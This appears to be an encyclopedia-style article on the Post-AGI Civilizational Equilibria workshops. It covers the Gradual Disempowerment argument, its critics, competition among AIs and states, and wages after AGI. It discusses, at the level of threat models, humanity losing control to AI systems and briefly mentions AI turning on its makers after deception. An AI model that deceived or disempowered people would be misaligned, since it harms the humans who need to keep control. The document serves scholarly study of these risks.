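# The Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshops

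## The workshops and the argument that led to them

The Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshops are a series of meetings that began in July 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically important work at least as well as people. The organisers ask what stable arrangement of society could leave people with real influence once AI outcompetes them at work and at thinking. They have called three meetings, in Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley, and invited economists, political scientists and historians as well as machine learning researchers.

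An equilibrium is an arrangement that persists because no actor strong enough to change it gains by doing so. In a country that drives on the right, for example, a driver who switches to the left alone risks a crash, so nearly everybody keeps right without much policing. An equilibrium is stable if it recovers from small shocks, as this one does when a confused tourist drifts across the road and returns after other drivers honk. A multipolar world has many centres of power, none of which controls the rest. A block of flats with thirty owners is a small example, since each owner can repaint a kitchen but none can replace the roof alone.

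The difficulty comes from combining the two ideas. A single ruler who cared about people could decide to look after them. But in a multipolar world of states, firms, people and AIs, an arrangement that is good for people lasts only if none of the strong parties would do better by abandoning it.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

The workshop series grew out of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud about how humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover. Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk had concerned people misusing AI, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or AI systems abruptly turning on their makers, perhaps after a period of deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers what happens if neither occurs and AI just keeps getting better and taking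 over more of the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case to the machine learning community in *Position*, published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

The case is a chain of six claims:

1. The economy, culture and states today broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
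3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people's hold weakens in both ways, and the systems may drift from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one aggravates trouble in the rest.
6. If they all go wrong together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to sustain themselves.

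Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, a culture or a state produces what people want. The argument depends mostly on the distinction between explicit and implicit alignment, which the authors illustrate with coffee. Alignment is explicit when firms grow, roast and sell coffee because people want it and pay for it. Buying works as a sort of vote, and since consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, these votes influence much of the economy.

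Most people get the money from work, though, and labour's share of US income is about 60%. A coffee company needs pickers, drivers and baristas, so it has to pay them and can't treat them so badly that they all leave. This safeguard for the public is a side effect of needing people, which nobody designed, and the paper calls it implicit alignment.

If the company no longer needed workers, nobody would lose the right to buy coffee, but many would lose the income that made the right worth something, and the company would no longer have a commercial reason to care whether they were fed, rested or educated. So the explicit hold depends on the implicit one more than it first appears to. Some other income could fill the gap, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and others discussed at the workshops whether it would. The authors argue that something would have to be put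 in place deliberately to fill it, whereas until now people have had an income because companies needed workers, without anyone having to plan it.

Politics has the same structure. Citizens influence government explicitly by voting and implicitly by supplying taxes, soldiers and clerks, all of which they can withhold. A rentier state, which lives on a source such as oil rather than on taxing its citizens' work, gives a partial picture of government without that need. In culture, people choose what to read and watch, but beliefs and customs have also needed human minds to pass them on, so a practice that ruined everyone who adopted it would eventually die out. That limit loosens too if AIs can write, recommend and imitate. The authors think implicit alignment is easy to underrate because no modern society has been entirely without it.

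The claim about bad rewards is a separate point. A firm may profit by keeping users hooked on an app they wish they used less. Human designers are limited by their skill and hours, and some by their conscience. An AI that does the same job better makes the existing problem worse, even if it obeys the firm perfectly. Getting each AI to follow its owner's wishes is therefore not enough, and this is perhaps the paper's most important consequence for the workshops.

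The authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. As an invented example, if everyone's income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people would be richer than today, but their share of the economy would be a fiftieth of what it was. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute because people with a tiny share of the spending power can be outbid for land and energy. Law or custom could prevent this by setting enough aside for people, but that depends on politics, which is one of the systems where people may lose influence.

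This is why the paper stresses failures that spread from one system to another. When markets go wrong today, people turn to the state, and when the state goes wrong they organise, publish, strike or withhold taxes. Each system checks the others. But economic power also buys influence over policy and the stories people hear, and policy and culture in turn shape who gets economic power. A population that had lost its bargaining power at work would enter elections with less money behind its cause and with AI writing more of the media. If people's influence over the economy, the state and culture all weakened at once, for the same reason, they could not rely on any one of them to repair the others.

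"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes four kinds of remedy: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and researching how to align whole systems. None of these describes the society they should lead to, and the workshops address that gap.

### Would people let it happen?

People fight over jobs, incomes and political standing, so it would be odd for them to lose these without protest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, builds a critique on this point. The paper examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society breaks down.

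Jedlička reads both scenarios as using only self-reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely. They leave out feedback that slows a process down, as when job losses provoke strikes or new laws, and they treat the public as onlookers. They also assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, towards a disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors call "global and permanent". Jedlička expects its course to vary by region. The European Union, with its tradition of worker protection and social insurance, might absorb the shock better than others, while the Communist Party's grip on the Chinese economy allows it to control deployment directly.

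As evidence, Jedlička cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recent cases include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 campaign in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

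Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could also set events off by themselves, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. With AI, though, the belief might prevent what it predicts. The paper uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

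Jedlička's critique doesn't weaken the six-claim chain's description of the present, in which people steer institutions partly by being needed. Jedlička's own examples depend on that description, since a strike hurts an employer who still needs the strikers. The critique also does little to weaken the claim that AI would serve bad incentives more effectively, though Jedlička fairly points out that an angry public can change the incentives.

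The objection challenges the step from replaced labour to lost influence. People who see their leverage going may use it while they have it to win ownership rights or legal limits that outlast it. The objection also applies to interdependence, since links between systems can spread resistance as easily as damage. For example, a shock to employment can become an election issue, and the election can change the economy. The objection also weakens the conclusion that the process would probably end in disempowerment everywhere. The argument then supports only the conditional claim that people will lose influence if AI replaces them across these systems and nothing interrupts the process. Jedlička mostly disputes the assumption that nothing will interrupt it.

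Jedlička seems more confident on that point than the evidence warrants. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the mills went on mechanising. Kulveit and his co-authors also have a partial answer, that a security apparatus strengthened by AI could suppress a revolt. Jedlička objects that they treat conflict only in passing and compare people in the absolute case to "cattle in an industrial farm", but doesn't show that the apparatus would fail. Some of the mechanisms in the critique would even advance gradual disempowerment. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people so attached to AI companions that they defend them politically.

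So the disagreement is largely about whether the backlash arrives while people are still needed. Jedlička attaches no probabilities and allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. Uneven spread counts against the argument only if a region that shields its people can keep doing so next to rivals that don't, and how much pressure states put on one another was disputed from the first workshop on.

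### The three meetings

The first meeting took place on 14 July 2025 with support from a University of Toronto research institute, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Schaeffer (2025), who attended and published notes the same day as *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, names Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit as the organisers.

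The meeting was almost certainly not part of ICML, although Schaeffer's title makes it sound as if it was. Smith (2025), in *What’s on the programme at #ICML2025?*, lists tutorials on 14 July and workshops on 18–19 July, and ICML gives the same workshop days. ICML also warned that it did not endorse events missing from its website. The meeting is best described as co-located, because it shared the conference's week and some of its attendees. The paper behind it did appear in the official proceedings.

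In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers gave their aim as working out how to safeguard human interests after AI surpasses human abilities. They wanted to draw on political theory, economics, history and mechanism design (the study of how to write rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result). They also named cooperative AI and hierarchical agency, which concerns agents made up of smaller agents, as a firm is made up of employees. They set five questions for discussion:

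- If each AI were faithful to one person, could that be enough to solve coordination problems on a global scale?
- Will the agents that matter tend to get larger and larger, exist at several scales at once, or do something else?
- Could future civilisations settle into several quite different states, as a ball can come to rest in one valley or another?
- Under Malthusian conditions, where a population grows until each member has barely enough to subsist, is it necessarily hard to preserve unusual values that bring no competitive advantage?
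- What evidence could help show which path the world is on?

The organisers called these questions empirical, but that description fits some of them poorly. No one can observe a population of AIs at subsistence level, and the question about one AI per person is closer to theory than to measurement. The last question is more empirical, and an answer to it would help with nearly everything else, including the dispute over whether public resistance is slowing the process or only happening alongside it.

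The programme had two keynotes and eleven shorter talks. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether good values can survive competition, and Richard Ngo spoke about living well in a world of very unequal powers. The other subjects ranged from corporate law to AI models that anyone can download. Beatrice Erkers of the Existential Hope project sketched two near-term futures, one in which countries coordinate to keep AI as a tool with little independence, and one that relies on spreading technology widely. Judging by the recordings that the Schwartz Reisman Institute lists, most speakers had five to eight minutes, which left little time to defend their ideas.

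Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) announced the second meeting in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. It took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, during NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The organisers described it as separate from NeurIPS, free, and by invitation only. Duvenaud and Douglas organised it with Kulveit, Stephen Casper of MIT and Maria Kostylew. They sought people from machine learning, political science, mechanism design, macroeconomics and history.

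They also stated two assumptions, that AI will sooner or later transform the world and that people will be able to control the most capable systems or align them, meaning get them to do what people intend. The second is a large assumption, since many researchers regard how to do this as the field's central unsolved problem. It makes sense for organising a day of talks, because it isolates the distinctive claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose their influence even to machines that do as they are told. But any good outcome worked out this way depends on that assumption, and readers who think alignment is unlikely will give it less weight.

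The meeting had three themes. On economics, the organisers asked what could redistribute economic power in a politically stable way once machines do nearly all the work, and what life without work would be like. On culture, they asked what becomes of companionship and art when the AI version is more compelling than the human one, and what happens if AIs develop a culture of their own. On governance, they asked how to keep people involved when the machine alternative is faster and better. The draft programme included Korinek on economics; Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on resisting disempowerment; Turan, one of the paper's six authors, on concrete mechanisms for a slow loss of control; and Kasirzadeh on taking human power after AGI seriously.

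For the third meeting, the organisers went back to the original name and booked two days, 23–24 May 2026, at Lighthaven in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* invited people from machine learning, economics, political science and sociology to consider which assumptions about civilisation AGI will break. Political economy and cultural change were themes again. The third theme put new emphasis on the role of AI itself: how AIs will think about themselves, what it would mean for them to be independent economic actors, and what forces will shape their dispositions. The main worry in December had been AI's effect on human institutions, whereas this theme treated AIs as becoming members of society in their own right.

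The announced speakers included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future", Samuel Hammond on statecraft, Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution, Sean Lavelle on military instability and Anton Leicht on "the permanent periphery". Krueger, another of the paper's authors, was due to speak about the mechanics of pausing AGI, which fits awkwardly in a programme about what to do once AGI exists. This account of the May meeting relies on the advertised programme because no recap or recordings had surfaced by December 2026. No announcement of a fourth workshop had surfaced by then either.

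The idea had meanwhile reached a general audience. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that one researcher described it as "a civilization-scale problem".

### What the participants made of them

In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, written the month after the first meeting, Duvenaud, one of the organisers, concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. The summary described the best plan on offer as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Duvenaud did not think humanity was obviously doomed, and found historical parallels useful for getting people to think about the future concretely.

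Duvenaud also regretted not having pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Duvenaud suspected that experts speculate too little, perhaps because it looks amateurish, and that precise guesses would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking is. The lack of precision made at least one talk harder to judge. Schaeffer wrote that it was hard to tell whether a talk on how technology has eroded public welfare in the past was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

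Duvenaud openly acknowledged that the workshop was awkward. It was meant to make people notice that there is no plan, but a day of orderly expert talks may give the impression that somebody has the matter under control. A conference devoted to the absence of a plan, though, would have been unproductive and unlikely to attract much attention. Duvenaud asked readers for suggestions.

By December the tone was slightly more optimistic. Douglas reported that nobody at the second meeting had good answers either, but that participants were starting to converge on some useful perspectives and approaches. This was an organiser's impression from the week after the event, and people can agree on how to approach a problem long before they agree on its solution. Douglas also described a split that the meeting's assumptions had hidden. Some participants thought alignment was easy and wanted to work on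 the remaining problems, while others thought it was hard and hoped that thinking about what would follow AGI would persuade people to halt it altogether.

Douglas also noticed that the attendees who became more hopeful seemed to do so because they saw other people working on the problem, while those who became gloomier had mostly been thinking about the problem itself. One reader who had not attended found this hard to believe, because effort is weak evidence of success and real cause for hope would have to come from signs that the problem was easier than people had feared.

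Another attendee of the December meeting made the more practical complaint that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of a world after AGI, the subjects in the workshop's title. The attendee thought this was partly because the questions are hard, but mainly because it is nobody's job to think about them.

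## Whether humane values and public welfare survive competition

The July 2025 meeting produced some arguments specific enough to examine in detail, and the most developed concern competition. Carlsmith's keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?", asked whether agents with good values can compete in the very long run with agents that lack them. In two shorter talks, researchers disagreed about whether rivalry forces states to treat their own citizens badly. If looking after people is a competitive disadvantage, arrangements that do so are unlikely to be equilibria.

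### Carlsmith's hardest version of the problem

Carlsmith expects human labour to be uncompetitive at almost every job once AI technology matures. But he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values determine what the work is for. AIs could likewise do all the labour on behalf of human values. That leaves the question of whether those values put whoever holds them at a competitive disadvantage.

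Humane values might lose out in competition because they are hard to build into a machine. Clicks are easier to measure than how well someone's life is going, so an AI designed to improve people's lives may cost more or take longer to build than one designed to get clicks. Researchers call this extra expense or delay an alignment tax, and Schaeffer noted that it can arise in development or deployment. Carlsmith sets this tax aside because a technical solution could remove it without settling whether humane values survive competition. For example, an AI that faithfully follows a rule against lying still competes with AIs that lie.

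Competition can also leave every party worse off. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. In a race to settle space, each party might spend enormous resources to arrive first, though all would prefer to go slower. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because everyone involved wants a way out and better technology may make binding agreements easier.

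He thinks people often confuse this problem with a harder one, in which good values lose even though no one is trapped in a race they want to leave. Whether that can happen depends on what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. For example, suppose an AI that wants only paperclips competes with one that wants people to be happy. Both need energy, factories and security first, so the second AI can do everything the first does until it is time to use the resources it has gathered.

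The assumption fails if a rival never wants to stop expanding and use its resources for something else. Carlsmith calls agents "locusts" if they want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip AI wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would welcome an agreement against such waste. Locusts would have no reason to sign, because they want to burn the resources.

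The assumption can also fail in less exotic ways. Good agents may refuse to exploit anyone, or may have frail humans to protect. They may spend effort ensuring that their successors share their values, or pause to reflect while a rival acts.

### How a small advantage adds up

An invented example shows how little advantage the locusts would need. Suppose they start with 1% of all resources and grow 10% a year, while everyone else starts with 99% and grows 9%. The missing percentage point could be what the others spend on leisure, care or art. Each year the locusts' holdings rise by a factor of 1.10/1.09, or about 0.9%, relative to everyone else's. The two sides are equal after *t* years, where

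(1.10/1.09)^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 503.

After a century the locusts would still hold only about 2.5% of the total, but after a thousand years they would hold about 99%.

This result depends largely on endless growth. By year 503 the others would own about seven billion billion times what they started with, which is hard to reconcile with any physical limit. If growth stopped after 200 years, the locusts would have only about 6%.

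The example also leaves out defence. If owners can easily defend what they have, the locusts' speed helps them only while some resources are unclaimed, and shares stop changing once everything has an owner. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel sure that defence would have the advantage in space. One reader of his talk put the chance that it would at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's value. That is a guess, but it shows that the disagreement is more about the physics of war in space than about ethics.

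Nobody in the example restrains the locusts, either. No one can bargain with them, but the other 99% can agree among themselves to hold them to 9% growth, which would keep the locusts at 1% indefinitely. This would be far easier in the first century than in the fifth.

The others could instead keep their share by giving up their leisure and art and growing at 10% too. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, they should do this. But they would have to postpone everything they value until the competition ended, and they would never get it if the competition had no end.

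### The price of restraint

The obvious response is to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. A society could forbid anyone to create such agents, or limit expansion, reproduction and military build-up. Carlsmith accepts some version of this but finds it frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The enforcer would need great foresight and control, and might become a tyranny or a monopoly that stifles all growth and learning.

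It would also have to watch for locust-like values on its own side. Most agents want money and power as means to something else, but an agent that starts to want them for their own sake may gain an advantage. Such values could therefore develop gradually among ordinary firms, states or AIs, and a ban on fully formed locusts would not cover the early stages.

An audience member at a longer version of the talk asked whether these arguments favour bad values, since bad agents may also have scruples and weaknesses. Carlsmith admitted that he was cheating a little, because he could choose the rival from all possible value systems, and the one that wins might never arise in actual competition. This seems the best reason to doubt that locusts are likely, and he treats it as a reason for hope.

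He also doubts that a locust world would be worthless. Its inhabitants would probably have to be very intelligent, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with intelligence. Their world could be as varied as an ecosystem, and people disagree about whether nature is good on balance. He still thinks unrestrained competition could be really bad, and concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on locusts, despite its dangers.

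### Could competition produce values people recognise?

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, gave a more hopeful answer at the December 2025 meeting. He argued that human values themselves came out of hard competition, so there must be something wrong with the assumption behind the fear of locusts, that such competition strips away every value except the will to reproduce (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*).

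Millidge's first example is plankton, which live under Malthusian conditions in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy and can't be best at everything. Each species also creates openings for others, and when one is very successful, its rivals benefit from specialising against it, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection. If the same effect occurred among AIs, the locusts' growth advantage would shrink as they became common, and the constant one-point gap in the example above would be unrealistic.

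Millidge argues that variety leads to values through cooperation. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another, so competition favors whatever holds groups together. Affection helps allies stay loyal, anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Many animals have versions of these drives, which Millidge takes as a sign that they aren't peculiar to humans. On this view, ideas such as justice and liberalism are later inventions that serve the same purpose in large societies, and a society of AIs might invent something similar.

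The animal evidence is weaker than it looks. Humans and dogs share a common ancestor, and people have bred dogs for affection, so the two are hardly independent cases. Millidge points out that cooperation has evolved separately many times, but ants are one of those cases, and few people would call an ant colony humane. Separate origins are much better evidence that competition produces cooperation than that it produces kindness.

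Millidge is careful to say that the values arise only under certain conditions, and AIs might fail to meet several of them.

| What the values depend on | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain individuals | One AI might become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from dealing with others | An AI with a single goal might want little that others can offer |
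| A risk of cheating, which makes honesty and loyalty useful | AIs might read each other's internal states, so that cheating hardly occurs |
| Memory and reputation | AIs would probably remember more and deal with each other for longer |
| Good communication | AIs could exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power, which makes general rules worth having | An AI might work out afresh each time whether betrayal pays |

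Memory and communication favour cooperation among AIs. Whether humans would recognise their values depends most on whether their computing power is limited. A person who follows the rule "do not steal" saves the effort of calculating the consequences each time, and comes to care about the rule. Very capable AIs might cooperate just as reliably without caring about such rules. AIs might also merge, which would make it unclear who was cooperating with whom.

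Several readers of the transcript objected that cooperation among AIs needn't include people. One compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, though a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful, since the second kind of friendliness ends when circumstances change. Millidge largely accepted these points. He replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so systematically, and that the cooperation it favours may leave humans out. With that conceded, his argument gives good reason to doubt that competition must end in locusts, but little reason to expect that whatever it produces will include people.

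Andrew Critch's 2026 essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination without communication. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. Critch asks how members of every kind of civilisation would answer if they had to say whether stealing is good or bad and were all trying to give the most common answer. He argues that they would say it is bad, because any civilisation needs stable expectations about who controls what, and the case for the opposite answer is much harder to make.

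This claim is about agreement on a verdict, and Critch stresses that those who recognise a norm may not follow it. A clever locust could give the right answer and still burn galaxies. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that the question combines two cases. Asked about each separately, civilisations might agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. Critch anticipates this objection and replies that such civilisations could still see why a wider ban would be useful at a larger scale. But his definition of stealing excludes predation that everyone has come to expect, so the norm might not condemn AIs that took resources from people in a regular and predictable way.

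### States under pressure

Carlsmith warned in his keynote against taking comfort from the recent success of liberal economies and elected governments. That record covers about a century and a small part of the possible political systems. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued with Allan Dafoe that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reported that the talk drew parallels with historical episodes. MacInnes and co-authors had published "Anarchy as Architect", a paper on the same subject, in December 2024. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, and the title suggests that this absence shapes how states are organized internally.

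The mechanism, as Schaeffer recorded it, resembles natural selection. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes. Over time, competition favours some institutions over others, regardless of their effect on welfare. A technology that looks harmless can make life worse if it gives a competitive advantage to institutions that keep welfare low.

In many places, for example, early grain farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than foragers, but farming fed more people on the same land. Grain is also easy to tax because it ripens all at once and is stored in granaries, and rulers who taxed it could raise armies that foragers couldn't match. Governments can also respond to competition deliberately. After Sweden routed the Russian army at Narva in 1700, Peter the Great conscripted peasants for life and later taxed every male peasant to pay for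 the army. Russia became a great power, with its peasants bearing much of the burden.

In the first example, societies with harsher institutions displaced others, while in the second, a ruler saw the danger and changed policy before losing the state. There is some evidence that governments react as that ruler did. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states, apparently because their leaders fear attack or coercion. This supports the idea that competition speeds adoption, but the study doesn't address how adoption affected people's welfare.

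*War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* presents a formal model that casts doubt on the familiar claim that war drives rulers to take more from their subjects. In the model, leaders face rivals at home and so take as much as they can whether or not they have enemies abroad. If that is right, peace between states would bring citizens less relief than MacInnes's argument suggests. Outside competition still tends to make states in the model larger and more centralised where they interact densely, provided their rulers already had reason to govern directly.

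MacInnes's conclusion applies under "sufficiently competitive conditions", so much depends on how strong the competition is. Since 1945, outright conquest has rarely eliminated a recognised state, and a government that can fall behind its rivals without disappearing has room to keep expensive protections. The argument would be more informative with an estimate of how much room governments have and whether advanced AI would reduce it.

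### The comparison with oil states

Competition has also given governments reasons to treat people well, since healthy soldiers and educated engineers help a state against its rivals. AI could remove those reasons while the rivalry continues. A state might then gain more security by spending money on data centres than on schools.

Rentier states are the closest existing parallel. Their governments can use oil money to buy off opponents or pay for police. The essay series *Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse" that economists associate with such countries. Duvenaud and several others at the workshops read the series in draft or discussed it with its writers.

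The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it kept both afterward. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits but little political power, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Political scientists still disagree about how far oil causes authoritarian rule and how far it helps existing authoritarian governments survive. These cases suggest that the institutions a country has before the windfall matter a great deal, so a democracy whose courts and elections work well when AI arrives may do better than the average oil state.

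However, oil can't do the work of clerks and soldiers, so rentier governments still need people for these jobs, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. These governments also sell their oil to economies that run on human work. AI could replace people in all these roles and in many countries at once, so a government could probably become more independent of its citizens than oil states are.

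### Patell's rebuttal

Immediately after MacInnes's talk, Liam Patell, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, disputed its conclusion. Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the more successful ones survive or are copied. According to the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Patell argued that with only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare.

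Patell spoke for six minutes and lists a paper, "Cooperation as Bulwark", as work in progress. Its title suggests that cooperation between the states protects their citizens. As of December 2026, the model's strategies and payoffs were not public, so outsiders could not check how much the result depends on them.

An invented game shows how that could work. Each year, two states choose whether to spare their citizens or squeeze them for military advantage. If both spare them, each state scores 3. If both squeeze, neither gains an edge and each scores 1. If only one squeezes, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In any single year, a state scores higher by squeezing, whatever the other does.

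Now suppose the rivalry continues into another year with probability *p*, and each state spares its citizens until the other squeezes its own, then squeezes every year after that. Sparing is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total. Squeezing first is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), because the state gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year. Sparing is at least as good when *p* is one half or more, so two states that expect a long rivalry can both spare their citizens without losing by it.

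However, mutual squeezing is also an equilibrium of this game, since a state that relents alone scores 0. The game shows that a good equilibrium exists, not that states will reach it, and Patell's result as reported is also only about existence. The good outcome also requires each state to notice what the other is doing and survive long enough to respond. If a year's advantage in AI were enough to win outright, the loser would have no later years in which to punish the winner.

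More states would make some of this harder. In the invented game, a state that cuts its people's welfare to punish one cheat also threatens neighbours who had kept to the arrangement, and they may feel forced to do the same. There would also be more governments to monitor. If each state independently had a 95% chance of keeping to the arrangement for a decade, the chance that all of them would do so is about 90% with two states and about 36% with twenty.

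Having more than two states also adds a protection, because the others can combine against one that cheats. Millidge notes that there is a big gap between being stronger than anybody and being stronger than everybody, and a coalition can restrain a state whose power falls in that gap. One small state that sacrifices its citizens' welfare needn't ruin the arrangement if the others are strong enough together to ignore or contain it. Whether welfare survives among many states thus depends on how many there are, how power is spread among them, and how quickly they can form alliances.

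AI might also change the number of states. Millidge argues that empires have stayed limited in size largely because rulers have to rely on other people. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province risks creating a rival, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact. If that made much larger powers possible, the world might move towards Patell's two states, and then perhaps to one. A single state would face no foreign competition, but its citizens would also have no rival government to turn to, so their welfare would depend on how much influence they still had over their own government.

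## Whether people keep income and ownership without work

Citizens who live on wages have leverage over a government that taxes them because they can withhold their labor. Several speakers at the 2025 meetings asked what would replace those wages and whether the replacement would give people comparable leverage.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Anton Korinek set out the basic economics in a lecture at the December meeting. For most of history, land limited what people could produce, and Malthusian conditions kept most of them near subsistence. Lords held the power because the supply of land was fixed and labourers were easy to replace. After the Industrial Revolution, labour became the bottleneck. The number of machines grew much faster than the number of workers, so employers had to compete for workers, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold.

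AI may move the bottleneck again, because an employer who needed more labour could start another server farm or build another robot. If a machine does a bookkeeper's work equally well for $2 an hour, employers have no reason to pay a human bookkeeper more, so the wage tends towards the cost of the machine. Korinek expects the lasting damage to be more to pay than to employment, since people who need money will accept lower wages.

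Wages could rise for a long time before machines can do all the work. Suppose a product takes ten steps and a firm has 100 workers, ten at each step. If machines take over five steps, each remaining step has 20 workers and output doubles. If machines take over nine, all 100 workers do the last step and output is ten times what it was. Firms will pay workers well as long as workers limit production, which ends once a machine can do the tenth step.

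In a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages fall somewhat earlier, when machines do about 80% of tasks and too many workers compete for the few jobs left. Korinek stressed that the figure depends on the numbers they chose. The rise before the fall is worrying because rising wages would be little evidence that workers were safe. The need for robots may delay the fall, since Korinek estimates that purely mental work makes up only 10–20% of the economy.

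Wages would still matter if AI made everything cheap, contrary to a common reply, because what people can afford depends on prices relative to their income. If food fell to half its price while a worker's pay fell by nine-tenths, the worker could afford only a fifth as much food. Korinek thinks something like this is plausible, because growing food takes a lot of energy and labour may get cheaper faster than energy does. Korinek also dislikes the term "post-scarcity", because economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, so even cheap goods are scarce.

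### A model in which total wages hold up

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy result about wages. The model assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. It distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, some of it alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but only where they earn too little to make automation worthwhile.

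A worker whose job AI can also do earns

wage = *A* × *c*,

where *c* is the compute needed to do the most demanding task the worker can perform, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces elsewhere. A person whose work would take a thousand units frees those units for something else and earns what they produce there. In the long run *A* and *c* settle at fixed values, so wages stop growing while output keeps growing with compute. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero.

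This limit may be some way off, judging by Restrepo's figures. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Together, the computers would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. But AI may need far less compute than a brain for most jobs, in which case the limit is closer and wages are lower.

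Total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo explains this by imagining a group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, they must produce at least as much there, and they earn what they produce. Some workers could lose badly while others gain, because this guarantee covers only total wages.

It also requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. But far fewer people own land worth renting out than own their labour.

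### What it would cost to pay everyone

Since most income in this model goes to the owners of compute, Restrepo suggests sharing it through public ownership or a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that inequality could grow greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive, so the case for sharing doesn't depend on mass unemployment.

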